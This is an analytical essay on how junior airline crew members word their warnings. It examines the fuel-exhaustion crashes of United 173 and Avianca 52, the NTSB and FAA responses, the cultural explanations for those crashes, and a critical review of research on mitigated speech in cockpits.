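The engineer's "Not enough" was unmitigated. He ranked below both pilots, but he contradicted the captain without a hedge, a question or an apology, and gave the reason in his next sentence.

In Fischer and Orasanu's scheme, the remark about low fuel is only a hint, and unlike "Clearance was to 9000!" it did not point to a single response. The captain could have turned toward the airport at once, hurried the cabin crew or decided that "low" was acceptable. He had also asked about a number on a card, so once the engineer supplied 3,000, the captain could reasonably think that they had dealt with the objection.

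The engineer had also been right to warn the captain that fifteen more minutes would leave them low on fuel. Had the flight landed at 18:05 as planned, it would have arrived with about 1,700 pounds, which was low but enough. The flight became fatal because the airplane was still flying away from the airport when the fifteen minutes ran out. At 18:05 the crew was discussing a warning horn and the automatic spoilers, the panels that rise from the wing after landing, and nobody mentioned that the fifteen minutes had passed.

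He had spoken once more in the meantime, saying "We got about three on the fuel and that's it" when the airplane was five miles from the runway with ten minutes of fuel. An immediate turn would probably have saved it, though the NTSB thought the accident became inevitable at around this time, after the first officer accepted a turn away from the airport at 18:01 and nobody proposed turning back.

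The captain plainly heard the figure. He said "Okay," and a minute later, when Portland asked about fuel, he corrected himself from four thousand pounds to three thousand. But he did not convert pounds into minutes. The transcript contains no remark such as "We've got ten minutes of fuel, we need to turn in now," which would have made the conversion for him and added a crew obligation statement.

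The first officer's remarks were weaker. Before the engine failed, he asked the engineer twice and the captain once how much fuel there was, and each time he got a number and let the matter drop. His question "Fifteen minutes?" may have expressed doubt, or he may only have been checking what he had heard. When the captain said "What I need is the wind, really," shortly before the 4,000-pound reading, he was plainly making a request. But a monitoring pilot who asks about fuel may only want the number, and the first officer's colleagues took his questions that way.

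Once the engine was failing, the first officer became blunt. He ordered the engineer to "Open the crossfeeds, man," meaning the valves that let an engine draw on another's tanks, but he only told the captain that they were losing an engine and that fuel was the reason. The NTSB dated his first "direct view" to 18:08:45, when he said, "Get this ... on the ground." This was phrased as an order, but the captain had asked for the approach a minute and a half earlier, so the decision had already been made.

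### Whether the juniors knew

The NTSB mainly blamed the captain, who had not properly monitored the fuel or properly responded to its low level and his crew's remarks about it. It listed as a contributing cause the other two crew members' failure either to fully understand how critical the fuel state was or to get their concern across to him.

Later accounts tend to say that the junior crew members knew fuel was low but failed to get this across to the captain. Flying's *A Watershed Event* says both of them realized the fuel was running out, while the captain "never fully understood that." According to a note on crew training in AVweb's *Close-Up*, the first officer "knew the aircraft was low on fuel" but did not express his concerns convincingly. This version makes a better lesson in speaking up, but the transcript only partly supports it.

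Mitigated speech explains the flight engineer's remarks poorly. When the number three engine was about to fail, he said, "Five thousand in there ... but we lost it." At 18:10:59 he was still puzzled. He said, "Boy, that fuel sure went to hell all of a sudden," and reminded the others that he had told them they had four thousand pounds. He had given that reading 14 minutes earlier, and the airplane burned some 3,100 pounds in that time at its usual rate. If he had been counting down to empty tanks, he would have been frightened by then, perhaps angry, but he would hardly have been surprised.

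It is harder to judge how much the first officer understood. He asked about fuel three times in ten minutes, noticed the failing engine before anyone else spoke of it and knew at once why it was failing. He may have been worried but confined himself to questions, or he may just as easily have been doing routine checks and looked at the gauge when an engine faltered. He survived, unlike the first officer at Tenerife, but the NTSB's report includes the captain's recollections and no account of what the first officer had understood.

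The NTSB leaned toward the view that the crew was unaware of the fuel state. It reasoned that anyone who was aware of it would have mentioned the time remaining, and nobody did until it was too late. Taken alone, this is a poor argument, because it assumes that a junior who knew would have spoken, which is the point in dispute. The engineer's surprise is much better evidence for the NTSB's view.

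Some evidence also points to deference. The NTSB wrote that a captain's stature and style "may exert subtle pressure" on a crew to think as he does. This captain had 27,638 flying hours. His first officer had 5,209 and had held that position on the DC-8 for only six months, while the engineer had 3,895 hours as an engineer. The FAA's later review of the accident, *United Airlines, Flight 173, N8082U*, suggests that this gap made the other two more likely to rely on the captain's decisions and less likely to question them openly.

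Those are reasons to expect deference, but the recording has only mixed signs of it. The engineer said "Yes, sir" to the captain several times, but the first officer called him "buddy," and the captain answered both civilly when they brought up fuel. He didn't dismiss a warning, as van Zanten arguably did with "Oh, yes." Under United's manual, crew members who noticed a departure from safe practice were also supposed to advise the captain so that he "is aware of and understands" the situation, and reading him a number did not meet that standard.

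The two alternatives may apply to different men. Softened wording could explain why the first officer asked questions and proposed nothing. It explains less about the engineer, who was direct when he saw a problem but seems not to have seen how fast it was growing. If he never worked out how many minutes of fuel remained, he had no figure to soften or withhold.

### Nobody assigned to watch the fuel

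The captain's attention was on the landing gear. The NTSB wrote that the problem had a "disorganizing effect" on him, and he returned to it long after there was nothing left to check. At 18:10, with one engine dead and the total fuel gauge showing about a thousand pounds, he asked the engineer to reset a circuit breaker to see whether the gear lights would come on. Investigators considered whether he had been burning off fuel on purpose to reduce the risk of fire if the gear collapsed. They found no evidence for this and thought he would have told his crew if he had been.

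Such fixation can be deadly even when nobody has softened a warning. The FAA compares United 173 with Eastern Air Lines flight 401, which flew into the Florida Everglades in 1972 while its crew was busy with a landing gear light. Nobody was properly monitoring the airplane's path as it descended, and 101 people died.

The engineer's duties included watching how far the airplane could fly on its remaining fuel, but at Portland, apparently, no one had the specific job of monitoring fuel while the others dealt with the gear. After the remark "Not enough," the captain had the engineer complete the weight card and call the Portland office. The engineer then finished the descent checklist, and at 17:57 the captain sent him back to check on the cabin. He was away for four minutes, and none of the two pilots' recorded conversation in that time concerned fuel.

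The airline's dispatcher wasn't tracking the fuel either. He knew that the flight had 7,000 pounds at about 17:41 and planned to land at 18:05, and he correctly judged that it would be low on fuel but safe if it landed then. United's rules required him to estimate an airborne flight's fuel only if it had been out of contact for 20 minutes or had been hijacked. The NTSB found that he had acted properly.

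If the captain had clearly assigned the engineer to call out the minutes of fuel remaining, the engineer could have said "ten minutes" without implying that the captain had forgotten something. The NTSB also wanted crews in this position to set a deadline for starting the approach, early enough to leave fuel for a second attempt at landing. With a deadline of, say, 17:55, a junior crew member would have needed only to point out the time.

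### Participative captains, assertive crews and a fuel limit

The NTSB's best-known recommendation from the accident, A-79-47, asked the FAA to have its inspectors urge airlines to train crews in "flightdeck resource management," with emphasis on "participative management" for captains and assertiveness training for everyone else in the cockpit. In the body of its report, the NTSB also recommended assertiveness training for cabin crew.

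The captain's role matters because the facts at Portland were spread among three people. The captain knew when he meant to land, the engineer had the gauges in front of him, and the first officer kept asking about fuel. If the captain had asked "How long can we stay up here?", somebody would have had to work out the time left, however timid the crew. Assertiveness training would have helped most if the engineer or first officer already knew the answer. If neither did, a more assertive engineer might have said "We've got about three on the fuel" more loudly without working out how long it would last.

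The FAA agreed quickly, as the letters in its *Accident Board Recommendations* show. In November 1979 it issued a bulletin that required its inspectors only to urge airlines to train their crews, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as satisfied the following March. United began training its crews in 1981, and other airlines followed.

The same collection includes a 1981 NTSB proposal that the FAA turned down. The NTSB asked the FAA to make airlines publish, for each type of airplane, the fuel level below which a crew should not delay landing. The FAA replied that its planning rules were adequate and that pilots in command already had the knowledge they needed. The NTSB objected that crews flying the same type of airplane gave widely different estimates of the fuel needed for an approach and a second attempt. The FAA did not change its position, and in April 1982 the NTSB closed the matter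 as "unacceptable."

A published fuel minimum would have helped a doubtful junior in a way that assertiveness training could not. OPSGROUP's point about clear breaches of procedure applies here. If the minimum were, for example, 6,000 pounds and the gauge showed 5,000, a first officer would not have to judge how worried to be or find a tactful way to say it.

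## Avianca 52 in 1990, asking for priority instead of declaring an emergency

Avianca flight 52, a Boeing 707 from Medellín, Colombia, ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island on the evening of January 25, 1990, killing 73 of the 158 people aboard. Eleven years earlier, another four-engine airliner had run out of fuel close to its destination, Portland. Avianca's captain had stated the danger plainly, ordering his first officer, who was handling the radio, to "Tell them we are in emergency." The first officer told the New York controllers that the flight was running out of fuel, but never used the word "emergency". At Tenerife and Portland, junior crew members had to warn the captain, whereas here the captain's warning had to go through a junior and then from one controller to another.

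### Three holds and a request

The flight took off at 15:08 for a trip of 4 hours and 40 minutes. It carried about 80,500 pounds of fuel, some 6,000 more than it needed, according to the NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991). But New York's Kennedy airport had fog and strong wind, and by evening it had one runway for arrivals. The FAA's traffic planners had let in 33 flights an hour, although the runway's standard capacity in such weather was 23. Controllers therefore made the Avianca crew circle for 19 minutes over Norfolk, Virginia, 29 near Atlantic City, and another 29 at CAMRN, a navigation point 39 nautical miles south of Kennedy.

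During each hold, a controller gives the crew a time at which to "expect further clearance". At CAMRN it was first 20:30, then 20:39, then 21:05. These times are estimates, given mainly to tell a crew what to do if the radio fails. The NTSB thought the crew may have taken them for promises and used up their reserve fuel while they waited.

When the first officer heard 21:05, he answered, "I think we need priority." The controller asked how long the flight could hold and which alternate airport it had. About five minutes, the first officer replied, "that's all we can do." Asked again for the alternate, he said Boston, but that it was full of traffic, he thought. The controller had to ask once more before he said, "It was Boston but we can't do it now," and added, "we run out of fuel now." (Boston would have been little use anyway. At 20:50 the observers there recorded a ceiling of zero feet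 and visibility of an eighth of a mile.)

That last answer was the most important thing the first officer said at CAMRN, but it did not reach New York's approach control. A second controller had been listening in to arrange the flight's transfer there. He started his telephone call to approach control at 20:46:24, just as the first officer began to explain about Boston, and later said that he did not hear part of the reply. He told approach control that Avianca "can only do 5 more minutes in the hold" and offered to set the flight up for its alternate if they could not take it. He did not mention priority or fuel. The controller on the radio had heard the whole answer but did not check what his colleague had passed on.

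Both controllers took the five minutes to mean that the flight could wait that long and then go to Boston. They cleared it to Kennedy at once and believed they had given the crew what they asked for. The crew had asked for priority and received a clearance within two minutes, so they had reason to think the same.

### "They are giving us priority"

Approach control treated the flight as routine. At 20:54 a controller said he would have to "spin" it, or turn it in a full circle to keep it behind other traffic. Duke (1992), in *Six Hours and 26 Minutes into a Four Hour, 40 Minute Flight*, estimates that this delayed the flight by six to eight minutes. The first officer read back the new heading without protest. The NTSB thought the crew should have realized from the turn that controllers were not expediting their arrival, and should have declared an emergency or at least asked for a direct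 route.

The cockpit recording starts only at 20:53, so nobody knows what the captain had told the first officer to say at CAMRN. The first officer may have softened a stronger order when he said "I think we need priority," or he may have said exactly what the captain wanted.

The crew knew that fuel was low. At 21:03 the engineer began reviewing the procedure for abandoning a landing with 1,000 pounds or less in any tank, and he warned that raising the nose too far could starve an engine of fuel. But the mood was not desperate. When they turned toward the airport, the first officer said they would have hamburgers that night.

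Two minutes later the engineer said of the controllers, "They already know that we are in bad condition." The captain first objected that the controllers were only bringing the airplane down, but then seemed to agree. The engineer or the first officer said, "They are giving us priority." (The NTSB's narrative attributes this to the engineer, its transcript to the first officer.) But when the crew called the tower six minutes later, they were third in line to land.

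A crew that thinks its warning has been understood has no reason to repeat it more forcefully, so neither politeness nor rank is needed to explain the crew's silence about fuel during this part of the flight.

During the approach, the wind changed sharply as the airplane descended, the captain let it sink well below the proper path, and the crew heard eleven automated warnings to pull up. At 200 feet, none of them could see the runway. The captain climbed away at 21:23, about nine minutes before the first engine stopped.

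### The captain's orders and the radio calls

The captain gave his orders in Spanish, and the first officer spoke to the controllers in English. The table uses the NTSB's translation.

| Time | In the cockpit | First officer on the radio | Controller's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:24:06 | Captain: "Tell them we are in emergency" | "We'll try once again we're running out of fuel" | "Okay" |
| 21:24:22 | Captain: "Advise him we are emergency," then "Did you tell him" | Nothing. He tells the captain, "Yes sir, I already advised him" | |
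| 21:25:08 | Captain: "Advise him we don't have fuel" | "Climb and maintain three thousand and ah we're running out of fuel sir" | "Okay," and a heading |
| 21:25:28 | Captain: "Did you already advise that we don't have fuel" | Nothing. He tells the captain that he has | |
| 21:26:35 | No order | Asked whether a turn 15 miles out is "fine with you and your fuel": "I guess so thank you very much" | |
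| 21:29:11 | No order | "Can you give us a final now" | "Affirmative," and a heading |
| 21:30:36 | No order | Told to climb: "Negative sir we just running out of fuel," then accepts 3,000 feet | "Okay," and a heading |
| 21:32:49 | Captain: "Show me the runway" | "We just ah lost two engines and ah we need priority please" | A heading for the approach |

(The NTSB's analysis puts the fifteen-mile offer before the captain's second order, and the FAA's later account repeats this. The transcript puts it two minutes after.)

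"We're running out of fuel" contains no hedge, and it would count as direct on Goguen and colleagues' scale. But the first officer softened the message by replacing "emergency", which obliges a controller to act, with a fact from which the controller had to infer that action was needed. As a request, this was a hint, like the Portland engineer's remark about running low. He also put it at the end of a routine reply about a heading, where it was easy to miss. He weakened the captain's later order too. The captain said that they had no fuel, but "running out" implied that some might be left.

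He may have believed his assurances to the captain. He had mentioned fuel to the tower fourteen seconds before the captain's second order, and he may have thought that was enough. Duke suggests that a wind report to another airplane may also have distracted him.

Information from the controllers was also getting lost before it reached the captain. At 21:25 approach control assigned a heading of 080 degrees, roughly east. The first officer read it back correctly but told the captain 180, which is south. According to Duke, the airplane flew away from the airport for more than a minute. The mistake looks like that of a tired man handling two conversations in two languages, and neither rank nor politeness explains it.

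The fifteen-mile offer was probably the best chance anyone had to clear up the confusion, since the controller had asked about fuel himself. When the captain asked what the controller had said, the engineer replied, "The guy is angry," and the first officer explained that they would go fifteen miles out to get back to the localizer, the radio beam that leads to the runway. The first officer left out the question about fuel, so the captain never had the chance to answer it. Their first approach had taken more than twelve minutes from about that distance, and the engines would now begin to fail in six minutes.

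The captain checked twice that his message had gone out, but he never asked what words the first officer had used. After the first call, he asked what the tower had said. The first officer gave him an altitude and a heading, and said he had told the controller that they would try again. He did not mention that the tower had answered the news about fuel with only "Okay". The NTSB thought the captain's English was probably too limited for him to follow the radio calls himself. The controller last called the flight at 21:34, about when it hit the ground, to ask whether it had enough fuel to reach the airport.

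### What each word required of a controller

American rules in 1990 attached quite different duties to words that sound alike.

| Words | Meaning | Controller's duty |
|---|---|---|
| "Mayday" or "emergency" | The flight is in distress | Give maximum assistance |
| "Pan-pan" | The situation is urgent | Treat it as an emergency and give maximum assistance |
| "Minimum fuel" | The flight can accept little or no delay on reaching its destination | Take note. This is not an emergency and gives no priority |
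| "Priority" | "Precedence, established by order of urgency or importance" | None in particular, according to the controllers |

The controllers told investigators that they would do their utmost for a flight that asked for priority, but that the word "priority" did not call for a specific response. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1991), a letter to the FAA, the NTSB accepted that the controllers had acted properly on the information they had, but was concerned that they attached so little significance to the word. It pointed out in its report that controllers are required to give priority handling.

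Under Avianca's route manual, pilots were to advise controllers of "minimum fuel" once they could no longer accept undue delay, but this did not imply a need for priority. Another item, which Duke quotes, applied to this crew's situation. If the remaining fuel suggested a need for traffic priority, the pilot should declare an emergency and report the fuel left in minutes. The crew said neither "minimum fuel" nor "emergency", and after leaving the hold they never gave a figure in minutes.

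A Boeing bulletin on low fuel advised crews to request "priority handling", and Avianca's own procedures also used the term. An Avianca captain testified that Boeing's training had given instructors the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same thing to a controller. If the first officer had learned this from them, he would have thought his request at CAMRN was an emergency call.

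### Washington's findings and Colombia's reply

The NTSB concluded that the probable causes were the crew's failure to manage the fuel adequately and their failure to communicate an emergency before the fuel ran out. The contributing factors it listed were that the crew had not used the airline's dispatchers for help during the flight, the FAA had managed traffic flow badly, and pilots and controllers had no standardized, understandable terms for minimum and emergency fuel. It also found that wind shear, fatigue and stress had contributed by causing the first approach to fail.

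Two of the five board members objected to parts of this. Christopher Hart denied that terms were lacking, since "Mayday" and "emergency" already existed and the pilots had failed to use them. Jim Burnett accepted the probable cause but voted against the report because he thought it was too easy on the controllers. He noted, among other things, that the tower controller had heard the flight was running out of fuel and had not told approach control.

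Colombia's civil aviation department had made a similar complaint in its comments on the draft. It wanted the findings to include the "inadequate handling of the flight itself" as well as the general congestion. It called the "spin" an unannounced holding pattern, imposed after the crew had asked for priority and said they could not reach their alternate. It added that the tower had not given the crew the reports of wind shear and runway visibility that other arriving crews received.

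The most interesting point in the comments was that approach control should have refused the flight. A refusal would have left the crew in a "less ambiguous situation" and forced them to do something else. This is persuasive because, with Boston out of reach, they would have had little choice but to declare an emergency. The controllers' quick help at CAMRN had made the crew's vague request seem successful. But the comments do not address the first officer's wording, and the captain's orders show that by 21:24 the situation was no longer ambiguous to him.

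### Deference, English or missing terms

Deference to the controllers is the explanation closest to mitigated speech. The first officer was 28, with 1,837 flying hours and only 64 on the 707. "I guess so thank you very much" sounds like someone who does not want to make trouble, and "The guy is angry" shows that at least the engineer was paying attention to the controller's temper. But the first officer's frequent "sir" is weak evidence of deference, because the controllers called him "sir" too. He also asked outright for his final turn and at first refused a climb.

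Deference to the captain fits the evidence worse. The captain was 51 and had nine times the first officer's experience, but a first officer in awe of him would probably have transmitted "emergency" as ordered.

Some pilots may avoid the word "emergency" because they fear a violation or the written report that follows, a possibility the NTSB examined. FAA officials confirmed that a report was required but said that pilots would not face unwarranted action. The recording does not show whether the first officer had either concern.

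The case for a language problem is stronger for the captain than for the first officer. The NTSB blamed much of the poor communication on the crew's limited English and limited knowledge of standard terms, but it also found that the first officer spoke English well enough for controllers to understand him. The word he left out, "emergency", was hardly difficult to translate from the captain's "emergencia". Limited English could still explain the first officer's "I guess so", since someone who learned the phrase as a polite "yes" might not hear the reluctance in it. It also explains why the captain could not tell that "emergency" had been left out.

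The lack of agreed terms explains the request at CAMRN well. The strongest evidence is that the first officer again asked for "priority please" after two engines had stopped. He can hardly have been trying to play down the danger by then, and he probably thought "priority" was a strong word. However, the lack of agreed terms doesn't explain his call at 21:24, when the captain had supplied the standard term and he used neither that nor "priority". Hart's objection is right about those last minutes, even if the majority was right about the hold.

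In the few seconds after an alarming missed approach, the junior pilot had to answer the tower, remember a heading and an altitude, and pass on an order. The transcript doesn't show whether he softened the order out of deference or simply said the part that came to mind.

The NTSB thought the accident might already have been inevitable by then, but Duke thinks a crew who had said "Mayday" or refused the long turns might have made it back. The crew would have had a much better chance if they had declared an emergency at CAMRN, more than half an hour earlier.

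### The argument from national culture

In *Anatomy of a system accident* (1994), the psychologist Robert Helmreich analyzed the crash using models of crew performance and of "latent pathogens", faults that go unnoticed in an organization until they combine with others. He also considered national culture. Colombia ranks high on "power distance", the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's measure of how far people accept and expect unequal power. Helmreich suggested that the two junior crew members may have been waiting for the captain to take charge and unwilling to propose anything themselves.

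The journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularized this in his book *Outliers* (2008). The chapter *The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes* portrays the first officer as hinting when he should have insisted, because he saw himself as a subordinate and was facing domineering New York controllers.

The transcript doesn't fully fit the theory. If Colombian juniors are especially obedient, the first officer should have said "emergency" when his captain told him to. Perhaps he felt the controllers outranked the captain, but if the theory allows that explanation, it would fit whatever he did. Crews at American airlines have also used softened or incomplete wording, including the Air Florida first officer and the United crew at Portland, and Americans score well below Colombians on Hofstede's scale. A single crash can't separate the effects of nationality from those of youth, fatigue and speaking a foreign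 language, so comparisons of American and European pilots on the same task are more useful.

*Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, by Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, describes national culture as one of three that affect a cockpit, along with the cultures of the pilots' profession and their organization. Avianca's organization explains a good deal about this accident. Its computer listed Boston as the alternate for every flight to Kennedy, whatever the forecast. The crew left with weather data nine to ten hours old, and no dispatcher was in touch with them as the delays mounted.

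Gladwell's other main example, Korean Air, has the same problem. In *The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes* he cites an audit that found crews smoking during refueling and holding up newspapers in flight, which would have made them miss a warning light. The audit also criticized the training of 747 first officers. These failings would be dangerous in an airline from any country. In 2013 the blog Ask a Korean! attacked this part of the chapter and used the term "culturalism" for the habit of explaining people's behavior by their culture, with or without good grounds.

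Culture may still have made the first officer slower to contradict a controller, but the recording cannot show how much.

### "Minimum fuel" and "Mayday fuel"

Within a month of the crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to remind airlines that their pilots must know the standard phrases, and to have controllers question unclear messages that might indicate an emergency. The FAA did both. In June 1991 the NTSB asked for a glossary of fuel terms, to be agreed with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards. It suggested, for example, that "emergency low fuel" could mean twenty minutes of fuel left. It also asked again for published fuel minimums, which the FAA had refused after Portland.

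The international wording did not change for another two decades. *Fuel Emergencies*, a guide for controllers, explains that until 2012 a crew about to land with too little fuel had no dedicated phrase except "Mayday". ICAO's new rules took effect on November 15 of that year and set two levels of fuel declaration. Both depend on the final reserve, which for a jet is enough fuel to hold for thirty minutes.

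- "Minimum fuel": the crew has committed to one airport, and any change to its clearance may mean landing with less than the final reserve. A copy of the rule in the pilots' forum thread *new section in the emergency procedures ICAO* includes a note that this is still not an emergency.
- "Mayday fuel": the crew calculates that it will land with less than the final reserve, even at the nearest airport where it can land safely. As the pilots' federation notes in IFALPA's *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel*, the added word tells the controller what kind of distress this is.

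Under these rules, the Avianca crew would have had to calculate at CAMRN how much fuel they would land with. Their first approach ended about 37 minutes after they left the hold, and the first engine failed nine minutes later. If they had landed on that approach, they would have had nine minutes of fuel left, or perhaps seventeen without the "spin". The rules require thirty, so the crew would have had to declare "Mayday fuel".

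The new terms have not ended the confusion. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has learned from incident reports that pilots and controllers often misunderstand and misuse "minimum fuel". The phrase still sounds like a request for help, but it does not give a flight priority.

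## Studies of how pilots word warnings and whether they succeed

To learn whether soft wording makes a warning more likely to fail, researchers need to compare the outcomes of many soft and blunt remarks, because a single accident cannot show this. Nobody knows what the Tenerife captain would have done if his engineer had shouted, and the Portland captain went on circling after his engineer told him bluntly, "Not enough." Goguen and colleagues counted remarks in accident recordings and found that the suggestions captains passed over were softer, on average, than the ones they approved. Fischer and Orasanu asked pilots to write and rate remarks, and captains rated a junior's hints above a junior's commands.

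### Eight accidents, remark by remark

Goguen and colleagues took their 1,725 remarks from eight accidents to American airliners between 1972 and 1982, including United 173, Air Florida and the Eastern flight that descended into the Everglades. They chose recordings in which the crew's coordination noticeably deteriorated or failed. They coded every remark on twelve points, including who spoke to whom, how soft the wording was, and whether anyone took up a new topic. For the tests, they kept only remarks between crew members about the flight and excluded checklist exchanges, because their wording is fixed and almost always direct.

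The researchers and the airline professionals agreed 80.1% of the time on how softly remarks were worded, but this figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which would be common if most remarks were direct.

The researchers formed their hypotheses from two of the eight transcripts, United 173 and a 1973 Texas International crash. They tested these hypotheses on the other six, which was sensible because the transcripts that suggested a pattern would be bound to show it. If the six supported a hypothesis, the researchers pooled all eight.

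The table shows the five tests that concerned softness. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Softer remarks | Compared with | p, six test transcripts | p, the other two | p, all eight | Remarks in all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
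| Requests to superiors | Requests to subordinates | 0.009 | 0.32 | 0.022 | 254 |
| Requests outside a recognized emergency | Requests during one | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.0003 | 278 |
| Requests outside a recognized problem | Requests during one | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.047 | 278 |
| New topics that nobody took up | New topics that someone did | 0.01 as printed, really about 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.0064 | 266 |
| Draft orders the captain did not approve | Draft orders he approved | 0.002 | about 0.2 | 0.008 | 62 |

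In the six test transcripts, the difference between ranks was statistically significant (t = 2.38) but small. The scores had a standard deviation of about half a step on the four-level scale, so if the two groups of requests were similar in size, the gap was about a fifth of a step. That is roughly equivalent to juniors adding one extra "would you" for every five requests. A chi-square test on the pooled data just missed significance.

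In the two transcripts that include United 173, the rank difference was not significant. Goguen and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few remarks, but their figures imply about 116 requests in those two transcripts, not many fewer than the 138 or so in the other six. The NTSB called for assertiveness training after United 173 crashed in Portland, yet this test gives no clear sign that the juniors in those two crews worded their requests more softly than their superiors.

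The result for failed topics needs correcting. The paper gives t = 1.65 with 182 degrees of freedom and prints p = 0.01. The right value for a one-sided test is 0.05, exactly at the usual limit, and for a two-sided test it is 0.10. The pooled result is still significant, but the stronger half of the evidence then comes from the two transcripts that had suggested the hypothesis in the first place. (There are other slips. The text gives 0.003 for the pooled emergency test and the summary table 0.0003, which is the one that fits the t-value. The pooled value for recognized problems should be about 0.037. Neither changes the verdict.)

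The test of draft orders comes closest to the situation of a junior crew member giving a warning. The proposals that captains did not approve were, on average, worded more softly than those they approved. The difference was clear in the six test transcripts, but these contained only 47 proposals. It was not significant in the other two transcripts, which contained 15.

In Goguen and colleagues' data, captains did 62% of the planning and explaining and their juniors 38%, although each side made about half of all remarks. The paper's summary reports this difference as a finding, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Crews planned more once they had recognized a problem (p = 0.0003) and less once they had recognized an emergency (p = 0.0002). This implies that crews should plan while they are dealing with a problem, because they may not have time later.

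### Twenty-five speakers

All these p-values are calculated as if each remark were a separate piece of evidence, but only 25 people made the remarks. A first officer who says "would you mind" once will probably say it again, so his tenth request is weaker evidence than his first.

How much this matters depends on how alike each person's remarks are. If every speaker makes m remarks, and ρ is the correlation between two remarks by the same speaker, then n remarks carry about as much information as

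n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The rank test used 254 requests, or about ten per speaker. With a modest correlation of 0.1, these would be worth about 134 independent requests. The t-value would fall from 2.01 to about 1.46, and p would rise from 0.022 to about 0.07. The true correlation could be lower or higher than 0.1, but the rank result clearly does not have much to spare.

Goguen and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that their sample consisted of speech acts, not crews or speakers, and that a remark influences only the few that follow it. They assumed the second point without testing it, and it doesn't account for speakers' habits, which last the whole flight. They also checked whether the most talkative speaker of each rank was unusually soft or blunt, and found that he wasn't. That is reassuring about those few men, but the sample still includes only 25 speakers.

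The same concern applies to the 62 draft orders, because only eight captains decided on them. One captain who rarely approved anything, paired with one soft-spoken first officer, could have produced much of the result.

### What counted as failure

The researchers counted a new topic as failed if no other speaker followed it up. By that measure, the engineer's question at Tenerife would have succeeded because the captain answered it, as would every question about fuel at Portland that got a number in reply. A request that the captain carried out silently would have counted as a failed topic. The measure shows whether a remark started a conversation, not whether it achieved its purpose.

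In this study, an emergency begins when the whole crew, including the captain, attends to the situation that led to the accident. Crews spoke more directly from then on. But this definition excludes the period when only a junior crew member has seen the danger, so the result does not show that juniors speak more directly in that situation.

The test of draft orders also does not show that soft wording caused the captains' inaction. First officers who are sure of their facts probably speak more directly than those who are guessing, and they are probably right more often. If so, even a captain who judged every proposal purely on its merits would approve more of the direct ones. The recordings can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the doubt behind it.

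All of these flights ended in accidents. Without recordings of flights on which a warning worked, this material can't show whether directness prevents crashes. Goguen and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own data and recommended training crews in a simulator to speak more directly, then measuring whether they flew better.

Some of their results also appeared in other analyses. Fischer and Orasanu report that earlier analyses of simulated flights also found that captains were more direct than first officers, and that both were more direct during problems and emergencies. Fischer cites a 1988 analysis by Linde, one of the three original researchers, in which captains were less likely to act on a first officer's suggestion when it was indirect.

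### What American pilots said they would say

Because comparable flights were scarce, Fischer and Orasanu gave every pilot the same eight written incidents, including the thunderstorm. Half the incidents were risky and half were not, and each half included both minor oversights and embarrassing blunders. In the first of their four studies, 157 American airline pilots answered, 69 of them captains and 88 first officers. Two coders independently classified a quarter of the answers and agreed on the type of remark 90% of the time.

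Captains used commands about three times as often as first officers did, and first officers used hints about three times as often as captains. Both became more direct as the risk rose:

- Captains' commands went from 47% of their requests to 63%.
- First officers' crew obligation statements ("I think we need to deviate") went from 4% to 16%.
- All of first officers' more direct requests together, meaning commands, crew obligation statements and suggestions, went from 24% to 47%.

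Even at high risk, however, first officers still hinted more often than they used any other approach. They also hinted more when a dangerous mistake was embarrassing to the captain than when it was a small slip. In safe situations they did the reverse and corrected the bigger mistakes more directly. Politeness theory therefore described first officers best when indirectness could do the most harm.

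Wording differed just as clearly by rank when pilots proposed to do something themselves, such as call the controller. Captains announced the action 91% of the time, while first officers asked permission 57% of the time.

The evidence for a rank difference is much stronger in these answers than in the accident transcripts. Fischer's 1997 interim report, *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication*, gives a chi-square of 274 for the difference, based on 1,569 requests by 144 pilots. This test also treats each answer as independent, but even if every pilot had given the same kind of answer every time, the statistic would fall only to about 25, which is still significant.

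The sample is a bigger concern. The researchers sent 1,000 booklets to three airlines and got 161 back, so the pilots who replied may have been unusually interested in communication. The airlines also differed. First officers at one used commands for 4.5% of their requests, compared with 13% and 14.6% at the other two. For the analysis of risk and embarrassment, the researchers had to leave out 50 of the 157 pilots. Those 50 generally rated the risky incidents as more embarrassing too.

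The pilots had plenty of time, and they wrote only an opening remark. Fischer stresses that nobody knows what the first officers would have said next if the captain had ignored them. Opening with a hint matters less if there is time to follow it up, as there was at Portland but hardly at Tenerife.

### Europeans and women

The second study presented the same incidents to 376 pilots from three European countries. The gap between captains and first officers was narrower than among American pilots. European first officers gave more commands than American first officers did, and European captains hinted more than American captains did. The researchers had expected a wider gap because surveys of pilots' attitudes had found European cockpits more hierarchical than American ones.

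First officers in the three countries also reacted differently to danger. One group, like the Americans, still mostly hinted but added crew obligation statements. A second group barely changed. The third switched mainly to commands, much as captains did.

A country's survey scores may not reliably predict what a first officer from that country will say. Fischer and Orasanu point out that a pilot who agrees that juniors should not question the captain may be describing what people do or what he thinks is proper. Either way, his answer doesn't show how he would word a question if he had to ask one.

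The third study compared 31 American women pilots (28 in Fischer's final report) with men who had similar experience. Earlier research on conversation had suggested that women would be more indirect, but the study found that directness varied with rank, not sex. Female captains mostly gave commands, and female first officers mostly hinted. The women gave reasons more often than the men, with 64% of their requests. With so few women, the study could have missed a moderate difference in directness between the sexes.

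### How pilots rated each other's wording

In the fourth study, 63 pilots from one airline imagined that they had just made each mistake and that the other pilot had commented on it. For every incident, they read one example of each type of remark and rated how effective it would be in getting them to do what the speaker wanted. The 31 captains read the remarks as coming from first officers, and the 32 first officers read the same remarks as coming from captains.

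Captains rated first officers' crew obligation statements, preferences and hints above their commands. First officers also rated captains' crew obligation statements above commands but, unlike the captains, did not favor hints. Ratings of direct wording rose when risk was high, but crew obligation statements were still rated above commands.

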